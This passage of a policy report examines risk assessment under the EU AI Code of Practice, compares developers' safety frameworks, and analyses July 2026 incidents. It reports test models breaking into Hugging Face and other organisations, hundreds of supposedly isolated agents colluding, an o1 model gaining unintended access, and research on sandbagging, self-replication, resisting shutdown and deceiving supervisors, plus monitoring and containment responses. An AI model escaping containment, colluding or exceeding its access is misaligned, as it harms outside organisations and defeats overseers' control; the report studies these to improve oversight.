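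Another of the institute's studies, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), shows how a mistake about timing can affect an estimate of harm. The median expert in biology or biosecurity put the yearly risk of a human-caused pandemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts did not expect this before 2030, but later testing suggested that a model had already done it by April 2025. A developer that relied on the expected date would have used 0.3%, when the experts' estimate for a model with that ability was 1.5%.

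The experts were wrong about the date, but their conditional estimate remained usable. Developers therefore have good reason to ask separately when a capability will arrive and how much the risk would rise if it did. As soon as a test shows that the capability exists, they can replace the predicted date without repeating the whole survey.

The forecasts that failed were about test scores, so these results do not show that experts also underestimate harm. A model can do better than expected on a test without causing the damage people feared. Forecasts of AI catastrophes have no comparable record, since no such catastrophe has happened.

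### How large the safety margin should be

Under Measure 4.1, the safety margin must be appropriate for the risk, but the Code does not set its size. The margin must take three kinds of uncertainty into account: the sources of the risk may change, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment; the assessment may be inaccurate; and the safeguards may fail, for instance because someone finds a way around them.

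On the accuracy of the assessment, Samwald and colleagues mention the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer should therefore keep its old forecasts and compare them with the results. Suppose its last three forecasts of when a model would pass a tier were 10, 20 and 10 months, but the models took 7, 10 and 6 months, or 70%, 50% and 60% of the predicted time. If its new forecast is 21 months, adjusting for the average error gives about 13 months, and adjusting for the largest gives 10.5. A cautious developer would prepare for a model to pass the tier in 10.5 months, before the next yearly review.

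Three forecasts are very little evidence, so a developer with a short record should also consider other people's records, including the Forecasting Research Institute's results. The record supports forecasting earlier dates for new capabilities, but not multiplying every estimate of harm by a fixed number.

To leave a safety margin, a developer could treat 50% as the limit when a tier begins at a score of 60% on a hacking test, or assume a failure rate of 1% rather than zero after 300 clean runs. If it does both and also doubles the estimated damage, the margins multiply, and it may withhold a useful model because of a small risk. The model report must include details of the margins, and it is better to record each one separately so that the developer and the AI Office can see how cautious the final result is.

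### Numbers or words

The main argument for numerical estimates is that people can check them. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If real damage does not rise from year to year, the developer knows it has to review the model. A prediction that damage will increase "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

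Words can also hide disagreement. In the 1950s, the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" in a report they had written together. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Two members of a safety team could likewise agree that a disaster is "unlikely" when one means 20% and the other means one in a million.

Numbers also make it possible to compare AI with other dangers and to set limits in terms of harm, as aviation does. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, developers' methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk currently differ too much for their results to be easily compared. If one developer reports a "moderate" risk and another a "low" one, the AI Office cannot tell which model is more dangerous.

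The main objection to numerical estimates is false precision. A figure of 3.7% looks like a measurement even if it comes from nine people's guesses, whereas a verbal estimate is clearly a judgement. Managers may also forget the range around the figure. In the cyber models, for example, human experts and a language model gave results that differed by more than a factor of ten for the same attack. A company could also adjust a few uncertain inputs until the total falls below its limit, and this might be hard for an outsider to notice.

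Describing likelihood in words instead of numbers does not remove the uncertainty. A developer that calls a risk "acceptable" has implicitly judged its probability low enough and still has to defend that judgment. The objection to numerical estimates applies to single numbers given without ranges or reasons, which the Code discourages by requiring developers to report their uncertainties and assumptions.

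Broad bands are a sensible compromise. The AI researcher Anna Wisakanto and her colleagues, whose work the methodology paper summarises, propose likelihood bands that each span whole orders of magnitude. A developer might say that a yearly probability is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. This is precise enough for someone to disagree with, but doesn't imply that the developer can distinguish 3.7% from 3.8%. Finer numbers make sense where there are data, as with common kinds of cybercrime. For a risk that nobody has experienced, bands are usually the most the evidence can support.

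### Very small probabilities of very large losses

Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable and whether its overall systemic risk is acceptable. One extreme scenario can determine the overall result if the signatory uses the obvious method of adding up the expected losses, as in this invented example.

| Scenario | Yearly probability | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
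|---|---|---|---|
| Large theft of data | 10% | $100 million | $10 million |
| Attack on hospitals | 1% | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Worldwide catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | $10 trillion | $100 million |

The catastrophe accounts for 77% of the $130 million total, although its probability is by far the hardest to estimate. If the true probability is one in a million, the total falls to $40 million. If it is one in 10,000, the total rises to about $1 billion. Doubling the probability of data theft would raise the total by only 8%, so even years of work on refining that estimate would hardly affect the result.

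A milder version of this problem appeared in the cyber models. In the human experts' estimates for ransomware, a few very large simulated losses raised the average above the middle half of the results, so the average alone would have given a poor idea of a typical year.

Developers should screen such scenarios for the minimum scientific support that the precautionary principle requires, rather than leave them all out, as some people recommend. If a catastrophe would be that large, it should strongly influence the decision, and ignoring it would treat its probability as zero.

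For the scenarios that remain, the developer can set a separate limit on the probability of catastrophe instead of counting catastrophes with ordinary losses. The limit should apply to all catastrophic scenarios together. If a developer accepted 50 scenarios with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each, the combined probability could be as high as 1 in 2,000.

As with the Hand formula, the developer can sometimes choose a precaution without knowing the exact probability. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year and would halve the probability of the catastrophe in the table is worth its cost if that probability is above one in a million. For an unprecedented event, deciding whether the probability is above that threshold will still depend partly on judgement.

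## What do developers' own assessments cover, and did they foresee the incidents of 2026?

The methods in the last two sections leave a developer with many choices about which risks to assess, which it records publicly in its framework. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI agree closely on biological weapons but much less on manipulation. All five companies had written about models escaping human control before July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models being tested had broken into other organisations' systems.

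### The frameworks in force

OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to severe harm and tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law and to summarise its framework under the EU's Code. This second framework names all four of the Code's specified risks.

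The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. None concerns cyberattacks or manipulation. Anthropic says the policy concentrates on the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most, and that separate documents deal with further legal requirements. Those documents may therefore cover risks that the policy leaves out.

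Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is in its second version, and xAI (2026) replaced its framework on 30 June.

| Developer | CBRN | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation | Loss of control | Further risks named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (governance framework) | Yes, with tiers for biology and chemistry | Yes | Named, but without tiers | Yes, with mostly exploratory tiers | None (self-improvement comes under loss of control) |
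| Anthropic | Chemical and biological only | No threshold | No threshold | Sabotage by misaligned systems | Automated research in AI, energy, robotics and weapons |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes, exploratory | Yes, as misalignment | Automated AI research |
| Meta | Chemical and biological only | Yes, including mass scams | No | Yes | Outcomes that need more research |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

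A framework can name a risk but give little detail about it. OpenAI defines three tiers for cyber offence. At the lowest, a model gives help that is already publicly available or assists with known methods. At the highest, it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. For manipulation, OpenAI defines no tiers and includes only a heading and a note that its approach is exploratory. It also does not yet estimate the probability and severity of this risk, though it does for the other three. The Code requires signatories to define tiers and make these estimates, so this looks like a gap in compliance, unless the full version that goes to the AI Office contains more than the public summary.

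xAI similarly names manipulation as one of four primary risk domains. It then describes its safeguards for the other three under separate headings and has no such heading for manipulation.

Developers' assessments are also weak on nuclear weapons. OpenAI says nobody can fully study the development of these weapons outside a classified setting, and promises more research. Anthropic's and Meta's thresholds don't cover nuclear or radiological weapons.

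The Code has clearly influenced what some companies publish. xAI (2025), the version from 31 December, had only two major risk categories, malicious use and loss of control. Six months later, xAI's list of risks matched the Code's, its footnotes cited the Code, and its methods for gathering outside information repeated most of the Code's examples in the same order. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still gave xAI a failing grade in July, and xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh.

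None of the five companies includes privacy, mental health or discrimination among its risk domains, although a signatory has to consider all three as candidates. Anthropic comes close to covering another candidate, concentration of power, because its threshold for automated research mentions rapid disruption to the global balance of power. For these subjects, Anthropic refers to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, Google DeepMind to its wider responsibility practices, and Meta to other safety and integrity processes. But it is unclear from the frameworks whether the companies ever considered them as systemic risks.

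### How a risk is added or dropped

| Developer | How the list changes |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety, security, legal and executive staff can propose changes. The legal department determines which updates the governance framework needs, and board committees oversee important ones. |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to oversee it. |
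| Google DeepMind | The company reviews its risk domains at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to doubt the framework. |
| Meta | Workshops with experts look for new catastrophic outcomes. An outcome must meet four criteria, and Meta can remove one that no longer does. |
| xAI | The company compiles a taxonomy, analyses the risks in it, decides which are systemic and writes scenarios for those. |

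Most of these procedures specify who decides but not how. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) found that Google's framework attributed its choice of domains to "early research" and described no formal method. Version 3.1 of the framework still gives that explanation. A commentary on the new version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers it an improvement overall but objects that it relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Google has been willing to extend its list of domains, adding manipulation in the third of four versions published in two years, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page.

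Anthropic has to justify its choice of risks more often than the other developers do. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must state the criteria it used to decide which catastrophic risks to assess. Readers can check whether those criteria still make sense, but only to a limited extent because, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes, the reports still rely largely on the company's own account of itself.

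Meta provides most explicitly for risks that nobody has described. It holds workshops to look for them, says it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario, and keeps a list of outcomes that it considers potentially catastrophic but cannot yet measure. On paper, a model can cross Meta's highest risk threshold because it poses a novel catastrophic risk whose likelihood or severity Meta cannot bound with current methods.

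### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the clearest published rule for choosing risks. The company tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. Persuasion is a good test of this rule because OpenAI tracked it from 2023 until April 2025.

| Criterion | What it requires | Does mass persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is an identifiable causal route from the capability to severe harm | Probably |
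| Measurable | OpenAI can adopt or build tests that closely track the potential for harm | Partly, since a test can measure changed opinions but not a changed election |
| Severe | The harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Doubtful |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI | Arguable, since propaganda is old but personal conversations with millions of voters are not |
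| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it | Doubtful, since opinions usually change slowly, though an election result is hard to reverse |

The last column is an interpretation. OpenAI stated only that persuasion did not fit the criteria, without going through them one by one.

For emerging risks, the most restrictive requirement is that a risk be measurable. A new danger rarely has a good test because nobody has had time to design one. A developer that tracks only what it can measure will therefore tend to add a risk only after researchers have studied it for some years. Meta uses almost the same criteria. It doesn't separately require risks to be measurable, but it considers a risk plausible only if it can define a scenario that it can simulate, which has much the same effect.

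Under the Code's filter, by contrast, a slow or reversible harm can still qualify, and measurability plays no part.

#### The second list

OpenAI keeps a second list, called research categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five criteria. In the 2025 version it contained:

- long-range autonomy, such as carrying out a whole cyberattack without human direction
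- sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly in a test
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model copies itself, acquires resources and resists shutdown
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving or colluding with the systems that supervise it
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

If a model reaches a threshold in a tracked category, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. For a research category, OpenAI commits to studying the danger and developing tests, but no result automatically triggers a safeguard. "Model autonomy" was a tracked category in the first version of the framework, from December 2023. In the 2025 version, OpenAI kept self-improvement as a tracked category and moved most of the rest of autonomy to the research categories.

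### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 framework graded persuasion like any other tracked risk. At the highest level, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, Fortune, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

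Apart from the five criteria, OpenAI's main reason was that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It would handle the rest through its usage rules and by monitoring for misuse after release. The governance framework repeats part of this argument, that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

That has some merit, because an influence operation needs accounts, money and an audience as well as persuasive text, and a laboratory test can't reproduce all of these. A company that runs a model on its own servers can instead look for thousands of accounts producing the same political message.

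*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a detailed critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion. But it argues that no society could cope with a model at the old framework's highest level for persuasion, even with advance warning, and that such a framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. The company also cannot learn from monitoring, before release, whether a new model is far more persuasive than the last one.

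According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI revised its framework after reports that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews. The new framework allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall risk did not increase.

Five months later, Google did the opposite. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that version 3.0 of the framework introduced a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google had much the same evidence as OpenAI and also regards the research as immature, but it responded by setting a provisional threshold that it expects to revise.

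OpenAI now names manipulation in its governance framework because the Code requires it, but has not restored its former tiers. The objection about tracking risks early is stronger. A provisional test would take OpenAI little work compared with its other evaluations, and the company could still monitor as well.

### What model reports say beyond the tracked risks

A model report, or system card, can mention a danger that the developer's framework does not cover. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from the first half of 2026, covers Meta's three catastrophic domains and, separately, matters outside them, such as the model's broader behaviour and the safety of its content. Meta also promises in its framework that these reports will describe undesirable behaviour that training has encouraged, including reward hacking (scoring well by a route the developer did not intend) and scheming.

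This second part is a natural place for an emerging risk to appear first, but a worrying result there does not move the model to a higher risk threshold. Meta may consider the result when deciding whether to release the model, though the framework requires no particular response.

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* is more relevant to what happened in July. It covers a mode in which several agents work together on one problem. Meta repeated its tests in the three domains and concluded that this mode did not change the model's risk thresholds. Meta had therefore recognised before the incidents that a group of agents might be more dangerous than one, but it had designed these agents to cooperate.

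### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also entered real organisations' systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, the company's first account, attributed the break-in to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. All of them were less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were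 mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

#### What people had already described

OpenAI had identified the general danger before the incidents of 2026. In its 2023 framework, it wrote that a model would need autonomy to copy itself out of its developer's control. Since 2025, its highest cyber threshold has covered a model that plans and carries out attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

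OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, published in September 2024, describes an episode that in hindsight looks like a mild version of what happened in 2026. Part of the set-up for a hacking test failed, and the model got the answer through the test's own infrastructure, by a route the testers had not intended. OpenAI considered the behaviour benign, but pointed out that the model had gathered access beyond what the task provided and used it to reach its goal. Nobody outside the company was affected. Apollo Research's scheming tests, published three months later, added evidence that models would sometimes act against the people supervising them.

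By the spring of 2026, other developers had put similar concerns into their frameworks. Google DeepMind had set a threshold at the level of stealth and situational awareness where it could not rule out a model significantly undermining human control. Meta had written that loss of control may be about as likely in internal use as in any other deployment.

xAI was more sceptical. Less than two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, its new framework called exact scenarios of losing control "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". Its example was a superintelligent system that escapes and wreaks havoc, which is a long way from what happened. But a developer that thinks mainly of the most extreme version may overlook a milder one that its current models can already bring about.

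#### What the reviews found missing

OpenAI admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, acknowledges growing risks from developing and testing models internally. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* paraphrases OpenAI as saying it had realised that its safety assumptions were not strong enough.

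OpenAI later wrote that the incident had shown why it should not rely on sandboxing alone, which means running software that developers do not fully trust in an isolated environment. OpenAI's governance framework lists sandboxed models with restricted outside connections among its security measures. The company had therefore identified the safeguard but had no adequate backup if it failed.

The Preparedness Framework's age was also part of the problem. Much of it dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and OpenAI's models were now approaching or crossing thresholds the company had first set that year.

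Outside reviewers had not identified this weakness either. In the same month as the break-in, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of evaluations and its varied use of external testers. Both are strengths, but a developer that has them can still run a test unsafely.

### Was the risk foreseen?

On one reading, the developers foresaw the danger but gave it too little weight while testing their models. Their frameworks support this reading, because most of them focus on release. For models that get around oversight, OpenAI applies its governance framework to released models and only "in some cases" to internal use. Google DeepMind requires mitigations against misuse, including cyberattacks, before external deployment but not for internal use or further development.

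Beginning an assessment with the finished product is especially risky when the developer runs cyber evaluations, because the assessment will miss the danger the model poses during testing. To find out the worst a model could do, testers often reduce its refusals and give it tools, so the version in the laboratory may be more dangerous than the one customers receive.

Anthropic's policy includes a plan to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or models. Such monitoring might have revealed the break-ins sooner, but the plan appears beside the threshold for automated research, as a measure for much more powerful systems. The policy's threshold for misaligned systems concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, and a break-in at one company falls far below that threshold.

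On the other reading, the form of the attack was new. Frameworks tend to describe what "the model" can do, as OpenAI's tiers do throughout, and a result for one model running alone may not hold for many running together. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance per run of starting something its testers did not authorise. If the testers run a single agent 300 times, there is about a 74% chance they will see nothing wrong. But if 1,200 agents run at once and act independently, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will start something unauthorised. If the others can read its messages, that one agent may be enough to get them to join in.

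This was only partly new, however. The Code had listed collusion between AI systems as a possible source of risk a year earlier, and the MIT repository had added a category for interactions between agents in 2025. OpenAI's second list mentioned collusion with supervising systems. But nobody appears to have published a scenario in which hundreds of agents in a company's own test organise themselves against an outside target.

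The first explanation is more convincing for the incidents as a whole. Press accounts of the Anthropic break-ins do not mention many agents, so a model under test does not seem to have needed large-scale coordination to enter someone else's systems. Monitoring would also have been useful whether one agent or 700 had taken part. The number of agents matters more for the size of the attack on Hugging Face and for how quickly people would have had to respond. A risk scenario as simple as "a model under test attacks a real system" would have covered both companies' incidents and suggested the right precautions, even if it had involved only one agent.

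### What changed in the assessments

OpenAI first responded to the break-in by pausing one kind of reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) for two weeks and keeping its largest planned training run of this type on hold. The company attributed the changes partly to early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the critical cyber threshold.

OpenAI also began to monitor training much more closely. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a system in which automated classifiers pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, with the aim of raising an alert within 30 minutes of detection. The Next Web puts the extra computing needed for the monitoring at roughly 20%, which may help explain why a company would not have adopted it earlier without a strong reason.

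OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a broader change in when the company assesses a model. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and it has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet the company's standards.

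One of the new tests addresses the unusual part of the July attack. OpenAI has groups of its most advanced models look for ways to get online, break through security barriers or contact other agents that should be out of their reach. The test carries a risk of its own, because OpenAI is again asking very capable models to break out of a controlled environment. If containment fails, much depends on whether the monitoring works.

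These changes mostly add safeguards and earlier reviews, and do not show that OpenAI has added a tracked category for groups of agents or for harm during testing. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but it had apparently not published a new version by mid-November. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* asked in August whether the next version would make the emergency measures permanent requirements. This matters legally because a published framework is binding in California, whereas a company can much more easily change a practice it has described only in a blog post.

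None of the other four companies appears to have issued a new framework since the incidents. Anthropic's current version took effect a few days before the attack on Hugging Face. Google's still exempts further development from its mitigations against misuse, so if a model reached the cyber threshold during testing, the framework would not require those mitigations until Google wanted to release it. The company's security controls and any assessment for misalignment would still apply.

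## How do regulators and auditors judge an assessment?

Frameworks and model reports are developers' own accounts of their work. In the EU, the AI Office can check those accounts against internal records and the model itself. Internal auditors, outside evaluators and, under Illinois law, independent auditors also review parts of the work. All of them can check fairly easily whether a developer followed its process, but they have a much harder time judging whether its list of risks was complete.

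### The AI Office's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it acts through the AI Office. It prefers to start informally. The European Commission calls its technical compliance dialogues, in which staff discuss a provider's practices with the provider, a "first tool of choice". If these are not enough, the AI Act gives it four formal powers, which it would normally use in this order:

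1. Request information (Article 91). The Commission can ask for the documents that the Act requires, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. It must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn the provider about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. Evaluate the model (Article 92). The AI Office can do this if the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.
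3. Require measures (Article 93). The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Impose a fine (Article 101). The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The second power is the most useful for emerging risks because the AI Office can investigate a systemic risk even if the developer left it off its list.

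The third power, under Article 93, does not expressly let the Commission order a provider to redo a poor assessment. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation and copyright, but Article 93 does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to assess systemic risks. The Commission can require safeguards only after an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can fine the provider for a poor assessment, though, and most companies would rather redo the work than pay the fine.

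The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million. The Commission can fine a provider only if the breach was intentional or negligent, so a provider that missed a risk can argue that a careful developer would have missed it too. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

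The AI Office has few people for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself. The AI Office can also get evidence from others. Companies that build products on a model have a legal right to complain about its provider, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool.

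### The first requests for information

Accounts differ on the date of the first formal requests. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, gives 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Two statements from the Commission on 26 August rule out the later date. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that it had used its new powers that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A spokesman said that it had already sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Both statements fit 24 August, the Monday of that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published the following weekend, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes.

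Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 companies had received questions about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered four subjects, according to Euractiv:

- how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model
- how much access they give to external evaluators
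- how they respond to safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Two of these, external evaluation and monitoring, are parts of a risk assessment. None of the published descriptions includes a question about which risks a developer considered and rejected. The AI Office may still have asked one, because providers of systemic-risk models also received additional questions about Article 55. The Commission also enclosed guidance on how it expects external evaluation to work.

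Each request was titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules on AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer, as Mondaq explains. Article 91, however, requires the provider of a model to supply the information. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company that did not reply.

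#### The incidents of July 2026

In October, the Commission disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the break-ins by their models. The AI Office considered the documents volunteered by the companies to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews. In November, the Commission asked for more information, including what changes the companies had made to their risk assessments, how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk's summary. Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

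The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 or January 2027, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it said only that it was assessing their replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

The companies may argue that the Act does not apply, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. However, this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a Commission official believes the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market.

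The Commission can reasonably argue that Article 55 applies before a model's release, because it expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development. That wording would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources describe the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that view, the Commission could treat the failure to consider such a break-in as the breach, rather than the break-in itself. The companies' argument is also weaker for any model in the tests that was already on sale.

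### What a reviewer can test

No complete list of real risks exists to check a developer's list against, so a reviewer has to examine how the developer produced it. Most of the material for this review comes from two measures of the Code.

Measure 7.3 requires the developer to describe in its model report how it identified systemic risks and to explain its assumptions about how people will use the model. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the developer must supply more if the AI Office asks. A reviewer can use these samples to check whether the model really failed a task or whether the scoring was wrong.

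Under Measure 10.1, the AI Office can also ask for the developer's records of its processes, its key decisions, and its reasons for relying on a particular best-practice or state-of-the-art method. The developer can keep these records in different places and compile them on request.

A reviewer can use these records to test four things.

| Test | What the reviewer compares | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
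| Did the developer follow its process? | The framework with dated records of each step | Staff wrote the risk scenarios after the release |
| Did it have good reasons for leaving a risk out? | Each rejected candidate with the legal criteria | "Not systemic", without any explanation |
| Did it search enough evidence? | The developer's sources with what was available | No search of incident databases |
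| Can it justify its methods? | The chosen method with the alternatives | A test of single conversations for a risk that develops over months |

The model report does not expressly have to name rejected risks, which is a weakness for the second test, but Measure 10.1 partly makes up for it. A decision to drop a risk such as emotional dependence on a chatbot is arguably a "key decision", so the AI Office can ask for the record of it. If the company recorded that it compared users of the old and new models and found no difference, the reviewer can examine the comparison. A company with no record has probably failed to follow Measure 10.1.

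A reviewer with little time can check a random sample of the candidate risks that a developer rejected. If the developer rejected 200, 20 of them without good reason, a sample of 20 has about an 89% chance of including at least one of the bad decisions. However, this works only for risks that the developer wrote down. To find one it never considered, the reviewer should make a separate list before reading the developer's, and then compare the two.

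The AI Office can also compare companies. If eight out of ten frontier developers assess a risk and two do not, the Office has good reason to ask those two why. Their models may lack the relevant capability, for example. The comparison is less useful when all ten leave out the same risk.

### Internal assurance

Most checking has to happen inside the company, because no regulator can read every record. Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. The roles resemble those in banks, where different people take risks, monitor them and audit the process.

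- Ownership: executives in charge of research and products manage the risks that their work creates.
- Support and monitoring: another executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps them and watches how they do it.
- Assurance: internal auditors, with outside auditors where appropriate, check whether the company's processes are adequate.
- Oversight: a committee of the board, or another independent body, supervises the whole arrangement.

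Suppose a company is deciding whether emotional dependence belongs on its list of systemic risks. The head of product gathers the facts, and the risk officer challenges any weak reasoning. The internal auditor checks whether the team read the research, whether it applied the Code's criteria, and whether anyone pressured the team to protect the launch date, but she does not make the decision herself. She reports to the board committee, so the executives whose work she has examined cannot simply set her findings aside.

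The European Commission's October 2026 report on allocating these responsibilities focuses on Measure 8.1 because its wording needs the most clarification. The report compares the measure with practice in other safety-critical industries and uses the comparison to produce a detailed checklist. An auditor could use such a checklist to see whether each role exists and whether one person holds two roles that should be separate. It would be less useful for judging whether the people in those roles are good at finding new risks.

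The requirements on resources (Measure 8.2) and risk culture (Measure 8.3) also affect the auditor. An auditor who can read the final report but not the team's working notes cannot give much assurance. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include an anonymous survey showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns. An auditor can use such a survey to help measure culture, but staff may be comfortable only because nobody has asked them to look for anything alarming.

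### Outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires a developer to have independent external evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or the developer cannot find a suitable evaluator. The evaluators must know the subject, have experience testing models and protect confidential information. They must also be free from the developer's financial, operational and managerial influence.

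The exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator matters for emerging risks because a newly described danger may have no experienced evaluators. To use it, the developer must have searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. If nobody suitable comes forward, the developer can proceed, but it must account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

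The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The experts asked for clarifications and suggested ways of scoring financial and managerial independence. The AI Office published its response in October, but says its views may change. Financial independence will be hard to score because somebody has to pay for the test. A laboratory that earns 60% of its income from a developer may be more reluctant to displease it than one that earns 5%.

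#### Testing a model and auditing an assessment

An evaluator who tests a model does a different job from an auditor who examines the assessment.

| | Testing a model | Auditing an assessment |
|---|---|---|
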